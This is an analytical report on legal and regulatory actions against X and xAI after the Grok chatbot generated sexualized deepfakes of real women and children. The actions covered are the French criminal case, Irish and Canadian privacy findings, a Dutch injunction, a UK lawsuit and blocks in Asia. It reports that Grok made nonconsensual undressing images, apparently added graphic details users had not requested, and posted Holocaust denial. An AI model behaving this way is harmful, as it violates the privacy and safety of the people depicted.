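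The Holocaust denial offense concerns a post in which Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a common claim among deniers. Grok later posted that this was wrong (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*).

On January 2, 2026, Bothorel and another member of parliament, Arthur Delaporte, reported Grok's sexual images to the prosecutors. Three ministers did the same under article 40 of the code of criminal procedure, which requires public officials to report crimes they learn of in their work. The ministers also alerted Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal online content, and the media regulator Arcom, according to *X's Grok AI Used to Undress Women and Kids* (Stahie, 2026).

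The prosecutors added the images to the existing case, which gave them a team that already knew the company. But this also tied the complaints of women and children to a dispute over political bias, making it easier for X to call the whole case political.

According to Reuters, the prosecutors also allege that people used Grok to sexualize victims of the fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. The prosecutors say experts told them that safeguards could have prevented such pictures. Three rival chatbots refused reporters' requests in January, which supports that view.

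### The search and the summonses

On February 3 the gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, searched X's Paris offices with Europol present (Paris prosecutor's office, 2026). A search lets investigators seize documents and data before anyone is charged. Europol, the EU's police agency, supports national forces but cannot search offices or arrest people. X denied wrongdoing and called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theater". X had a point about the publicity, because the prosecutors announced the search on X while it was under way, in a message that also said they were leaving the site.

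The prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to voluntary interviews on April 20. Interviewees are not under arrest and may leave or stay silent, but investigators record any answers and can use them later. The prosecutors described Yaccarino as X's legal manager and Musk as its de facto manager, meaning they believe he ran the company whatever his formal title. They said the interviews would let both explain their position and any plans to comply with French law.

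The evidence about Grok seems weaker against Yaccarino than against Musk. People were already using the chatbot to undress women in her last two months at X, but she left before the surge in December. The case against her may therefore depend more on the algorithm and on how X handled data.

Neither of them appeared on April 20. Musk could refuse without breaking the law, and the prosecutors said the investigation would continue. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, compares the case with that of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, whom French police arrested in 2024 after he flew into Paris. Uren argues that X enforces its rules, if imperfectly, while Telegram had let large criminal markets flourish. The distinction is fair for posts that users upload, but Uren overlooks the @Grok replies, in which xAI's own model made the pictures.

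### The company-value theory

In March the French newspaper Le Monde reported that prosecutors thought the controversy over Grok's images "may have been deliberately orchestrated to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI. The prosecutors confirmed this, according to CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026). On March 17 they had alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets.

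The prosecutors' public argument that the scandal was planned rests on motive and timing. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) quotes them as saying that X was "clearly losing momentum" and that the merged SpaceX and xAI planned to sell shares to the public in June. They have published no message, order or witness statement showing that anyone planned the scandal.

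The public evidence that Musk encouraged the bikini trend is much stronger than the evidence that he did so to manipulate the market. He promoted the editing feature and joined in the trend, which coincided with what X called record engagement. Those facts fit the manipulation theory, but the trend was already under way when he joined in, and he could have done so because he found it funny. The scandal also led to investigations and lawsuits that SpaceX later had to disclose to investors, so encouraging the trend would have been a risky way to raise a share price.

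Musk responded in French on X by calling the prosecutors "mentally retarded", according to News Central's *France Probes Musk Over X Deepfake Controversy*. Neither US agency has announced any action on the alert. The offenses that the prosecutors listed in May do not include market manipulation, so the French judges are not formally examining that theory.

### The US refusal to help

France needs American help to compel interviews or the production of evidence in the United States. In April, the Justice Department rejected several French requests, including one for help in compelling interviews, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). In a letter seen by the Wall Street Journal, the department wrote that France was using criminal law "to regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary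 to the First Amendment.

The Paris prosecutors said they did not know about the letter and stressed their independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026). Musk welcomed the refusal, writing "This needs to stop."

The Justice Department's argument is reasonable for part of the case. Holocaust denial is generally lawful speech in the United States, and a government that prosecutes a site over the political slant of its algorithm could easily abuse that power. The argument is much weaker for child sexual abuse material, which the First Amendment does not protect, and American prosecutors bring such cases themselves. The department could have helped with that part of the case and refused the rest.

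The refusal makes the investigators rely more on what they seized in Paris, what X's employees tell them and what is public online. That may be enough to show what Grok published, but proving what Musk knew will be harder because the most useful internal messages are probably in the United States.

### Investigating judges take over

On May 6 the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, the next stage of a serious French case. Investigating judges, who are independent of the prosecutors, now lead the investigation and must look for evidence both for and against the suspects.

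The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced on May 7 that it had asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp. and two xAI companies under formal investigation. The judges can do this only if they find serious or consistent evidence that a suspect may have taken part in an offense. They first summon the suspect to respond. If the suspect stays away, they can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect as placing the suspect under formal investigation, so they can proceed without Musk.

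English-language reports often call this step "preliminary charges". Newsday (2026) wrote that prosecutors were "seeking charges" against Musk. But formal investigation does not mean that a case will go to trial. The judges may refuse the prosecutors' request. An investigation can take years, and at the end the judges either send the case to trial or drop it.

The prosecutors added three offenses to their February list, all concerning personal data or private messages. The maximum penalties below come from France's Penal Code and, for denial, its 1881 press law. An accomplice faces the same maximum as the main offender.

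| Suspected offense | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing sexual images of minors | 5 years and €75,000 |
| Organized distribution of such images | 10 years and €500,000 |
| Publishing sexual deepfakes online without consent | 3 years and €75,000 |
| Denying crimes against humanity | 1 year and €45,000 |
| Organized fraudulent extraction of data | 10 years and €300,000 |
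| Organized tampering with a data-processing system | 10 years and €300,000 |
| Organized running of a platform for illicit transactions | 10 years and €500,000 |
| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | 5 years and €300,000 |
| Processing personal data without adequate security | 5 years and €300,000 |
| Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence | 1 year and €45,000 |

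In January, itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reported a lower maximum penalty for sexual deepfakes of two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. This is the basic penalty, which French law raises when the picture appears online.

French courts do not normally add these maximums together when they try several offenses at once, so someone convicted of everything on the list could face up to 10 years in prison and a €500,000 fine. A company can be fined five times as much, €2.5 million, which is about 2 percent of the Commission's €120 million fine. The case therefore threatens the executives far more than the companies' finances.

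The deepfake offense may also help women whom other laws leave out. It covers sexual content and does not require particular body parts to be visible, so a French court could apply it to a bikini edit with a sexual pose. The court would still have to decide when a picture of a woman in a swimsuit becomes sexual.

### What has happened since May

On June 29, e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection association, announced that it had joined the case as a civil party, which lets it take part in the proceedings and ask the judges for particular investigative steps. An association can do this even when no family has come forward, as children in the pictures may not know that the images exist.

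In August, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) described unconfirmed press reports that French magistrates might challenge X's status as a mere host of other people's posts. French and European law protects hosts that play no active part in selecting or approving content. Treating X as a co-author of everything on the site would be a radical change, with serious consequences for ordinary speech. Holding the companies responsible for pictures that Grok itself generated would be a smaller step and easier to defend.

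Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section and also led the Durov investigation, had a book about her work, *Cybercombattante*, due out on September 2. In it, she calls for Musk to face formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). Publishing it during an open case gives X another reason to question her neutrality. She doesn't decide whether Musk will face formal investigation, and neither the judges nor the prosecutors have announced a decision on the request.

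### Ireland's files on individual images

In January the head of the Irish police's cybercrime bureau told a parliamentary committee that officers were investigating 200 reports of child sexual abuse images or related material, all from Grok. Police first assess whether an image is criminal, then try to identify the person responsible, according to The Irish Post's *Oireachtas meeting hears gardaí are investigating 200 reports of Grok abuse images*.

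By March 3 the number of investigations had risen to 244. The Irish Times' *Number of Garda investigations into Grok AI images rises to 244* (2026) reports that Assistant Commissioner Angela Willis first said they all concerned children, but then said that about half involved child abuse imagery as the law defines it. Both statements can be true if the other half involve images of children that may not meet the legal definition. The January description, which also included "indicator material", supports this reading. The figure is therefore not a count of confirmed child abuse images, and it doesn't show how many cases led to charges.

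Willis also said that people had reported fewer than 10 cases involving intimate AI images of adults. On X, by contrast, images of likely children made up less than 1 percent of the sexualized images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample. Irish police get most of their referrals about child abuse material from the National Center in the United States, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí investigating 200 reports of child sexual abuse images generated by Grok*. No similar system reports pictures of adults, so a woman usually has to find the picture and go to the police herself.

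She may then find that Irish law doesn't cover her case. Under a 2020 act known as Coco's Law, someone who shares an intimate image without consent and with intent to cause harm faces up to seven years in prison. A user who joined the trend can say he meant it as a joke, or argue that a bikini picture isn't intimate. Willis agreed that cases involving adults are more complicated and said changes to the law were under consideration, according to Holmes, in *Grok management prosecutions for AI child abuse images not ruled out*.

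Under their approach, Irish police can identify the person who requested an image without settling whether xAI is also to blame. Asked whether police were also investigating Grok's management, Willis said they were "not ruling anything out" and would start with users if the evidence led there. She said police had ample scope to investigate anyone who aided or abetted the making of such images of a child. Ireland's Director of Public Prosecutions would decide whether to bring charges.

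## Privacy regulators and privacy claims

Under privacy law, a photo of an identifiable woman is personal data, and a company needs a legal justification for altering it, however revealing the result is. A privacy regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whether the altered picture is intimate, whereas Irish police may have to decide that about a bikini picture before they can pursue the person who made it. In 2026 the privacy reasoning led to a finding against X and xAI in Canada and a court order in the Netherlands.

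### Why an altered photo is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in almost the same form after Brexit, protects any information relating to an identifiable person. It applies to nearly everything a company can do with that information, including collecting, altering and publishing it. The company that decides why and how to use the data, called the "controller", needs one of six legal grounds to do so. The most obvious is consent, but a company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if the person's own interests don't outweigh them. xAI would struggle to argue that a stranger's wish to see a woman undressed outweighs her objection.

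The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned that a deepfake is personal information under Canadian law, even if it is inaccurate, because it appears to be about a specific person. The Commissioner therefore rejected the argument that a picture contains no real information about the person shown if the model invented the body. This is sensible, because a false entry in someone's credit record is still about them, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid privacy law because its information is wrong.

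The GDPR's exemption for people who use data for purely personal or household purposes doesn't extend to a company that supplies the tools, even when a user made the picture.

Privacy law doesn't cover images of invented people. A child who doesn't exist has no personal data, so a regulator has to use another law to deal with a generated image of one.

### The Canadian finding

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, had been investigating X since February 2025 in response to a complaint. On January 15, 2026, he expanded that investigation to include Grok's explicit images and opened a related one into xAI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). He published his findings on both companies on June 11.

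Canada's privacy law for businesses applies to foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to the country. xAI had about 1.3 million daily users there, and X had several times as many. The law also protects people who have never used either service, which consumer protection law mostly doesn't.

Dufresne found that the companies had broken two duties. The first was to obtain valid consent. A company generally needs a person's express consent if the information is sensitive, the person wouldn't reasonably expect the use, or the use creates a real risk of significant harm. He found that sexualized deepfakes met all three conditions. Someone who posts a vacation photo for friends doesn't expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual picture, and some people in the photos hadn't posted them at all. The companies acknowledged they had no process for obtaining consent from the people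 shown.

X and xAI argued that they didn't need one because the user collects and uses the photo, and does so for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, which Canadian law exempts. Dufresne replied that X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. An exemption for personal purposes is a poor fit for a company that sells subscriptions. X and xAI also said in their own privacy policies that they collected what users posted or uploaded.

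The second duty was to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne accepted that X and xAI had a legitimate business interest in an image editor, but not in one that allowed nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. He found that they could have offered a safer editor at comparable cost by adding strong safeguards before the launch. Rival chatbots' refusals in January suggest that such safeguards were possible, but he gave no cost figures.

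He also conceded that checking the consent of everyone in a photo might be impractical on a site like X. He wrote that, in that case, the companies should have used effective safeguards to prevent the pictures.

### What the companies had assessed

The investigation revealed that both companies had carried out privacy impact assessments, which are written studies of how a product could harm people's privacy. X assessed the Aurora image model but didn't update its assessment to include Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after xAI introduced it. In the update, X claimed that the events of late December showed "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol", but Dufresne found the companies' response too slow.

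xAI assessed Grok in general but not @Grok, which it considered just another way to reach existing services. That may be true of the data @Grok uses, but it ignores the extra harm of posting the results in public.

xAI had foreseen that people could use its model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It nevertheless rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. One of those safeguards was a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in, which was supposed to push abusers toward accounts that xAI could ban. This does little to stop someone who is already logged in, as everyone who tagged @Grok on X was. According to Dufresne, xAI hadn't considered that large numbers of people might make such pictures if the safeguards were inadequate.

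### What X and xAI agreed to, and what they refused

Dufresne recommended that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show him that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, saying that their recent improvements made a suspension unwarranted. They also disputed his conclusions and said they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent abusive images. But they accepted his other recommendations:

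- a formal process, within six months, for anticipating privacy problems in image tools and other new products
- yearly audits of Grok's safeguards by an independent third party until they have fully resolved the deepfake problem
- evidence, within six months, that they regularly search for deepfakes that get past the safeguards
- a progress report, within three months, on clearer warnings to users and better assessments before release

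The audits are the most valuable of these commitments, because most of what the public knows about Grok's failure rate comes from small tests by reporters. The six-month deadlines fall around December 11, 2026. The investigation found the complaints "well-founded" but not resolved. It has ended, but Dufresne is still monitoring the companies.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada could not force the companies to suspend anything. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) explains that current law gives him no power to issue orders, and he is asking Parliament for that power and the power to impose fines. He can ask the Federal Court, normally within a year of his report, to order a company to change its practices, but he isn't known to have done so here.

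The finding could still influence other companies. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads it as a warning that AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as the uses they intended. But developers who read the report will also see that X and xAI rejected its most important recommendation and kept the product running.

### The Dutch court order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, is the only campaign group known to have won a court order over Grok's images. On February 4 it wrote to the companies demanding that they stop Grok from undressing people without consent and from generating child sexual abuse material. It received no reply at first, and later that month it asked a judge in Amsterdam for an urgent injunction.

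On March 6 the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted either kind of image. Three days later, after a meeting with the lawyers, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photo of a real man into a video of him undressing. Offlimits also used it to generate a sexualized picture of a fictional girl who Offlimits said looked about 14. Grok undressed men more readily than women when The Verge tested it in February, so the same weakness may have allowed the video.

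The Amsterdam District Court (2026) ruled for Offlimits on March 26. The judge found that the video appeared to breach the man's rights under the GDPR, since nobody disputed that Grok had processed his personal data and Grok had not checked whether he consented. For child abuse material, the judge applied general Dutch tort law instead, because the children might be invented.

The companies' evidence about their safeguards was weak. They claimed that Grok could not generate child abuse material, but also argued that nobody could technically guarantee 100 percent compliance. They said that Grok had refused when they repeated Offlimits' requests, but admitted that they had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are prohibited. Such tests are difficult for developers because a successful one could itself create illegal material, but without them the companies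 could not justify their claim that Grok was unable to generate it.

They also argued that users make the pictures and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge held that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. The court could grant an injunction without deciding whether xAI was liable alongside its users, a question that has taken up much of the American litigation.

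| Company | What the court prohibited |
|---|---|
| xAI | Using Grok to make or distribute sexual images that fully or partly undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and making or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X Corp., which runs X outside Europe | Offering Grok on X while xAI is violating the ban on undressing people |
| X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe | Offering Grok on X while xAI is violating either ban |

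Each company also had to confirm in writing how it was complying. The penalty for violations is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million per company. If all three reached the limit, they would owe €30 million in total, about as much as SpaceX's AI division lost from operations every two days in 2025.

Editing a photo to replace a woman's dress with a bikini partly undresses her, so the order's words "fully or partly" probably cover many edits that the EU's new ban on nudification tools leaves out. xAI could still argue that a particular bikini picture isn't sexual.

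The order's ban legally covers only people who live in the Netherlands, so xAI would not violate it by generating an undressed image of a woman who lives in Brazil. Offlimits (2026) says the order still applies worldwide in effect, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives. Its lawyer, Karlijn Han, made the same argument in Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. The argument is persuasive in practice, because unless xAI can recognize Dutch residents, it can reliably protect them only by protecting everyone.

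The order took effect immediately, but it is interim and does not settle the companies' liability. No appeal or penalty payment has been reported. The deepfakes Wired found on grok.com in June don't by themselves prove a violation, because the women in them may not have lived in the Netherlands.

### Ireland and the UK

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is X's lead privacy regulator in the EU, as Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026), in *X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok's sexualized images*, note. On February 17 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X's Irish company over sexualized images that people had apparently made with Grok and published on X. It covers images of people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, including children. GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* lists four articles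 of the GDPR at issue:

- **Article 5** sets the basic principles. A company must use personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, for a stated purpose, and keep it accurate and secure.
- **Article 6** requires one of the six legal grounds for each use.
- **Article 25** requires a company to build privacy protection into a product from the start and make the protective settings the default.
- **Article 35** requires a company to assess a risky use of personal data before it begins.

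X's setting for blocking Grok's edits could matter under Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection by default, because people have to turn the setting on themselves. The Canadian findings may be useful under Article 35, which requires companies to assess the risks of high-risk data processing before it begins. X updated its assessment to include Grok Imagine only after the Irish inquiry had begun, although its Irish company may have kept separate records.

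Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. That limit applies to breaches of Articles 5 and 6, and the limit for Articles 25 and 35 is 2 percent. The Irish regulator can also order a company to stop using data unlawfully, which the Canadian commissioner can't do. Before making a final decision, the Irish regulator must share a draft with other affected European regulators, who can object, and this often adds months.

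Since April 2025, the same regulator has been running a separate inquiry into whether X's Irish company could lawfully use people's public posts to train Grok. A decision in that inquiry would not settle whether Grok could lawfully generate images of those people undressed.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office contacted X's Irish company and xAI on January 7, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). The ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into both on February 3. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they designed Grok with safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

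The British privacy investigation includes xAI, so it can examine pictures that people made privately in the Grok app, most of which Ofcom can't investigate. In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes calls the privacy investigation arguably more straightforward than Ofcom's because its legal questions aren't new. The maximum privacy fine is £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Neither the Irish nor the British privacy regulator is known to have reached a decision on the images by early December.

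### Jess Asato's claim

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing xAI to stop Grok from generating sexualized images. On January 6 she posted that using AI to strip women without consent was sexual assault. About five days later, people began asking Grok for abusive images of her. The results included pictures of her in a bikini and a video, made from a television interview, that showed men drugging and assaulting her. She alleges that Grok added details to the video that no user requested, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

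Asato sued xAI at the High Court in London in June for breaches of data protection law and misuse of private information. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* says the case raises fundamental questions about AI developers' liability for what their products generate. Her lawyers rely partly on xAI's permissive system prompt, which they say led Grok to accept requests that other chatbots would refuse.

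Misuse of private information is a civil wrong that English judges developed mainly in cases against newspapers. The claimant must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The court then weighs her privacy against the defendant's freedom of expression.

The company disputes the first step in a defense dated October 29. It says it removed the images that broke its rules, including the video. It argues that sensible people would see the rest as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

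English law offers her a partial answer. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal said that information can be private whether it is true or false. But that case concerned a book that readers might have believed, while xAI says nobody would believe these pictures. Moosavian (2026), in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets of unauthorised intimate deepfakes*, argues that judges could extend the law to cover such pictures in small steps. They would have good reason to, because several of Grok's victims said they felt violated by pictures they knew were fake, so the harm doesn't depend entirely on deceiving anyone.

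Asato's data protection claim avoids this problem, because an obviously fake picture can still be made from a real person's data. The company argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that the company has admitted rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If the court agrees that this happened, the company will find it much harder to present itself as a neutral toolmaker.

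Asato wants damages, a declaration that xAI broke the law, and the deletion of every copy of the images. She also wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can never generate manipulated images of her again. xAI says she isn't entitled to such an order, and the court has not decided the case. Compliance could be awkward, because a filter that protects only Asato has to recognize her face, so xAI would need to keep data about it. xAI could protect her without keeping that data if Grok refused to sexualize any real person's photo.

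## Blocks and government orders in Asia and Brazil

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, two days before Ofcom opened its investigation and more than two weeks before the European Commission did. Malaysia followed on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. All three had restored access by the start of February, largely because of the companies' promises. India, Japan and Brazil sent demands to X instead of blocking Grok.

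### The legal grounds for the blocks

Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation for private companies that run online services. Article 9 requires them to ensure that their systems do not "contain, facilitate, or disseminate" prohibited material, according to The Peninsula's *Indonesia suspends access to Grok over AI-generated explicit content* (2026). Because the rule covers "facilitate", a company can break it just by offering a tool that makes prohibited images, so the communications ministry didn't have to settle whether Grok or its user had created them.

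The state news agency, Antara (2026), calls the ministry's authority under the regulation broad. Three days before the block, the ministry had announced an investigation and warned that it could cut off both Grok and X. Alexander Sabar, who heads its internet supervision, said early findings showed that Grok had no specific rules against making pornography from people's photos, Antara reported. He also pointed to Indonesia's new criminal code, in force since January 2, which punishes pornography offenses with up to ten years in prison.

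Malaysia gave the companies more chance to respond. Its communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and 8, citing section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which bans obscene and grossly offensive material online. X replied on January 7 and 9. *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026) reports that the regulator found X was relying mainly on users to report bad pictures and had not addressed the risks in the tool's design. The objection was fair, because users can only report a picture after Grok has made it.

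By January 22 the MCMC had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok, including police reports, social media tags and a report that the regulator filed itself, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). The low number doesn't reliably show how many Malaysians suffered this abuse, but it suggests that the regulator acted on what Grok could do, without waiting for many complaints.

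On January 15, Henry Aguda, the Philippines' secretary of information and communications technology, announced a block on Grok, and the telecommunications regulator ordered all internet providers to carry it out, according to GMA News. They did so within 24 hours. The Manila Times' *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* (2026) reports that the country cited its Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 and its Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009. Citing the 2009 act was odd, because the country had replaced it with a broader law in 2022.

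Trajano (2026) argues in *Grok* that the three governments could move quickly because they had experience blocking sites for pornography, gambling and illegal sales. Trajano doubts that religious conservatism explains the blocks, since other religious societies with similar problems did not block Grok. Indonesia's ministry had blocked more than 2.7 million items of "negative content" in 2025, about three quarters of them related to gambling, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026).

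Powers that let officials stop an abusive tool within days can be used just as quickly against lawful speech. Turkey had already used its blocking powers against Grok in July 2025, after the chatbot generated insults about President Erdoğan. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found that people in Turkey could still use the chatbot, because the authorities had targeted particular posts. Indonesia was therefore the first country to announce a block on Grok as a whole, although Turkey had restricted it earlier.

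### What the governments blocked

Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said on January 13 that the country's restriction applied only to Grok and not to the whole of X, according to Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026). Indonesia had threatened to block X but announced only that it was cutting off the Grok application. Some reports described the blocks as if they covered X, which these statements don't support. For example, eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported that internet providers had to stop requests to any X server. The UK never banned Grok, although Trajano mentions a British ban.

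It is less clear whether the governments meant to block Grok inside X. The Indonesian minister, Meutya Hafid, did not say which of Grok's services the block covered, according to Ashri's *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* (2026) in the newspaper Kompas. Fahmi told Malaysia's parliament that providers had to restrict the app "across websites and mobile platforms", but when the MCMC lifted the restriction, it referred to "the Grok application on the X platform". In the Philippines, BitPinas' *[Update] Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) found that providers had blocked the website and the standalone app and that Grok on X was still available, although some people using X's mobile app got a connection error when they tried it.

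Internet providers can block grok.com by refusing to look up its address, but they can't easily block the @Grok account because it is part of X's own site. To stop its replies, a government would have to block all of X or persuade X to switch them off in that country.

The blocks therefore mainly affected Grok's website and app, where people made the more explicit pictures in private. They had much less effect on the public replies that had caused the scandal, although X had already stopped non-subscribers from getting images in those replies on January 9. The blocks also didn't stop users in other countries, so someone in London could still edit a photo of a woman in Jakarta.

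Campaign Asia's *Philippines follows Indonesia, Malaysia to ban Grok over AI deepfakes* reports that users in the three countries still reached Grok through virtual private networks. Kompas tried Grok's website and Grok inside X on January 12, two days after Indonesia announced its block, and both answered questions. Only paying X subscribers could freely use the image features. Ashri suggests that the block had not yet reached everyone.

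Grok's account told one user that the Malaysian block was "pretty lightweight". That description may not be reliable, but the account was still replying to people in Malaysia days after the block began. Even an easily avoided block can reduce casual misuse, because many people won't bother to get around it. Nobody seems to have measured how much use of Grok fell in any of the three countries.

### What the companies promised, and who checked

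Indonesia kept its block the longest. X met the ministry on January 13 and promised to prevent people from using Grok to make pornographic content and to act against accounts that broke the rules, according to the Indonesian National Police's *X Commits to Prevent Grok AI From Generating Pornographic Content* (2026). But almost two weeks later, Meutya told members of parliament that Grok was still blocked because the government was not yet certain that it complied.

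X then sent her a letter listing stronger technical protection, limits on certain features, revised policies, and procedures for responding to incidents, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. The published summary doesn't specify which pictures Grok would no longer make. The ministry restored access on February 1, on the condition that it could cut Grok off again.

Sabar said the ministry would verify X's claims and test them continuously. He called the letter "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Continued testing is sensible, because a company can weaken a filter at any time. But the ministry lifted the ban, its strongest form of pressure, before it finished checking whether the measures worked.

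Malaysia relied even more openly on X's assurances. Fahmi met X's representatives on January 21 and told parliament the next day that people could no longer misuse Grok to generate sexually explicit or obscene images. The MCMC lifted the restriction on January 23 after considering X's explanations and "initial confirmation", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator promised to keep monitoring Grok but did not say what measures X had taken. It had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, without explaining what these would involve.

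Fahmi's assurance was much stronger than the evidence from elsewhere. Days after Malaysia restored access, Grok still complied with most of Reuters' test prompts in the US and UK. xAI may have applied stricter filters in Malaysia, so Fahmi could have been right about his own country, but the Reuters results show why a regulator should try the tool before accepting such a claim.

The Philippines had asked more of xAI than the other countries had. Renato Paraiso, a senior official at the country's cybercrime center, wanted the company to remove Grok's ability to generate pornographic content altogether, according to The Star's *Philippines bans Grok website, eyes X talks as backlash grows* (2026). The technology department said it expected "concrete, enforceable actions, not just assurances". Three days into the block, before officials held their planned meeting with xAI, the department said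 the company had dealt with the immediate misuse.

Accounts of xAI's promise differ. Paraiso said the company had told his agency that its platform would "no longer allow any content manipulation", according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety pledge* (2026). Taken literally, this would end all photo editing in the Philippines, even harmless edits. In Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026), the technology department described a much narrower promise of tighter limits on requests involving real people and stronger enforcement of xAI's rules. This version is closer to what X had announced worldwide on January 14.

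Of officials in the three countries, only Philippine officials said they had checked the safeguards before lifting the block. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," Paraiso said. The department referred to a technical assessment by several agencies, but also said it had based its conclusion on information from xAI. Its published account includes no test results.

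Aguda also offered xAI an incentive, saying that if it protected the Philippines, the government would unblock Grok and "you can use us as reference in other countries", according to Marketing-Interactive. This may have encouraged xAI to cooperate. But the offer was generous given that the block lasted five days, because a regulator elsewhere might have taken the reference as proof that the safeguards worked.

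### India threatens X's legal immunity

India's information technology ministry sent X a notice on January 2, before any of the blocks. The ministry demanded that X remove obscene content, review Grok's safeguards, act against offending users and report back within 72 hours, a deadline it later extended to January 7. Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of parliament, had also asked the ministry to review Grok's safety mechanisms.

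The ministry warned X that it could lose its protection under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, much as Section 230 does in the US. Section 79 protects a platform only if it takes due care and removes unlawful material when the authorities properly order it to. Without that protection, X could face lawsuits and prosecutions over anything its Indian users posted, including posts unrelated to Grok.

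That makes the threat powerful, but the ministry can't carry it out alone, since Indian courts decide whether section 79 protects a company in a particular case. It is doubtful that the section ever covered the @Grok replies, because xAI's own model generated those pictures. The threat may therefore have mattered more for ordinary posts on X than for the images that prompted the notice.

X responded to the notice within days. It publicly warned users on January 3–4, and on January 11 Indian officials said that it had acknowledged its mistakes, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. Even if every blocked item was a Grok image, the total would equal about 0.1 percent of the 3 million sexualized images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated worldwide. X may have counted only material connected with India, so this comparison doesn't show how much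 of the Indian material it removed. Blocking those posts also did not stop Grok from making new images.

### Requests from Japan and Brazil

On January 9, Japan's Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, formally asked for improvements and gave them written questions. A week later the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said X had not replied. The government said it might issue "administrative guidance" (official but nonbinding advice) under the AI Promotion Act if it saw no improvement.

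Japan's AI law depends on voluntary cooperation and contains no penalties. If X had ignored the request, the government could have made another one under that law, but it could not have forced xAI to change Grok. Japan could still use its criminal laws against people who made or shared illegal pictures.

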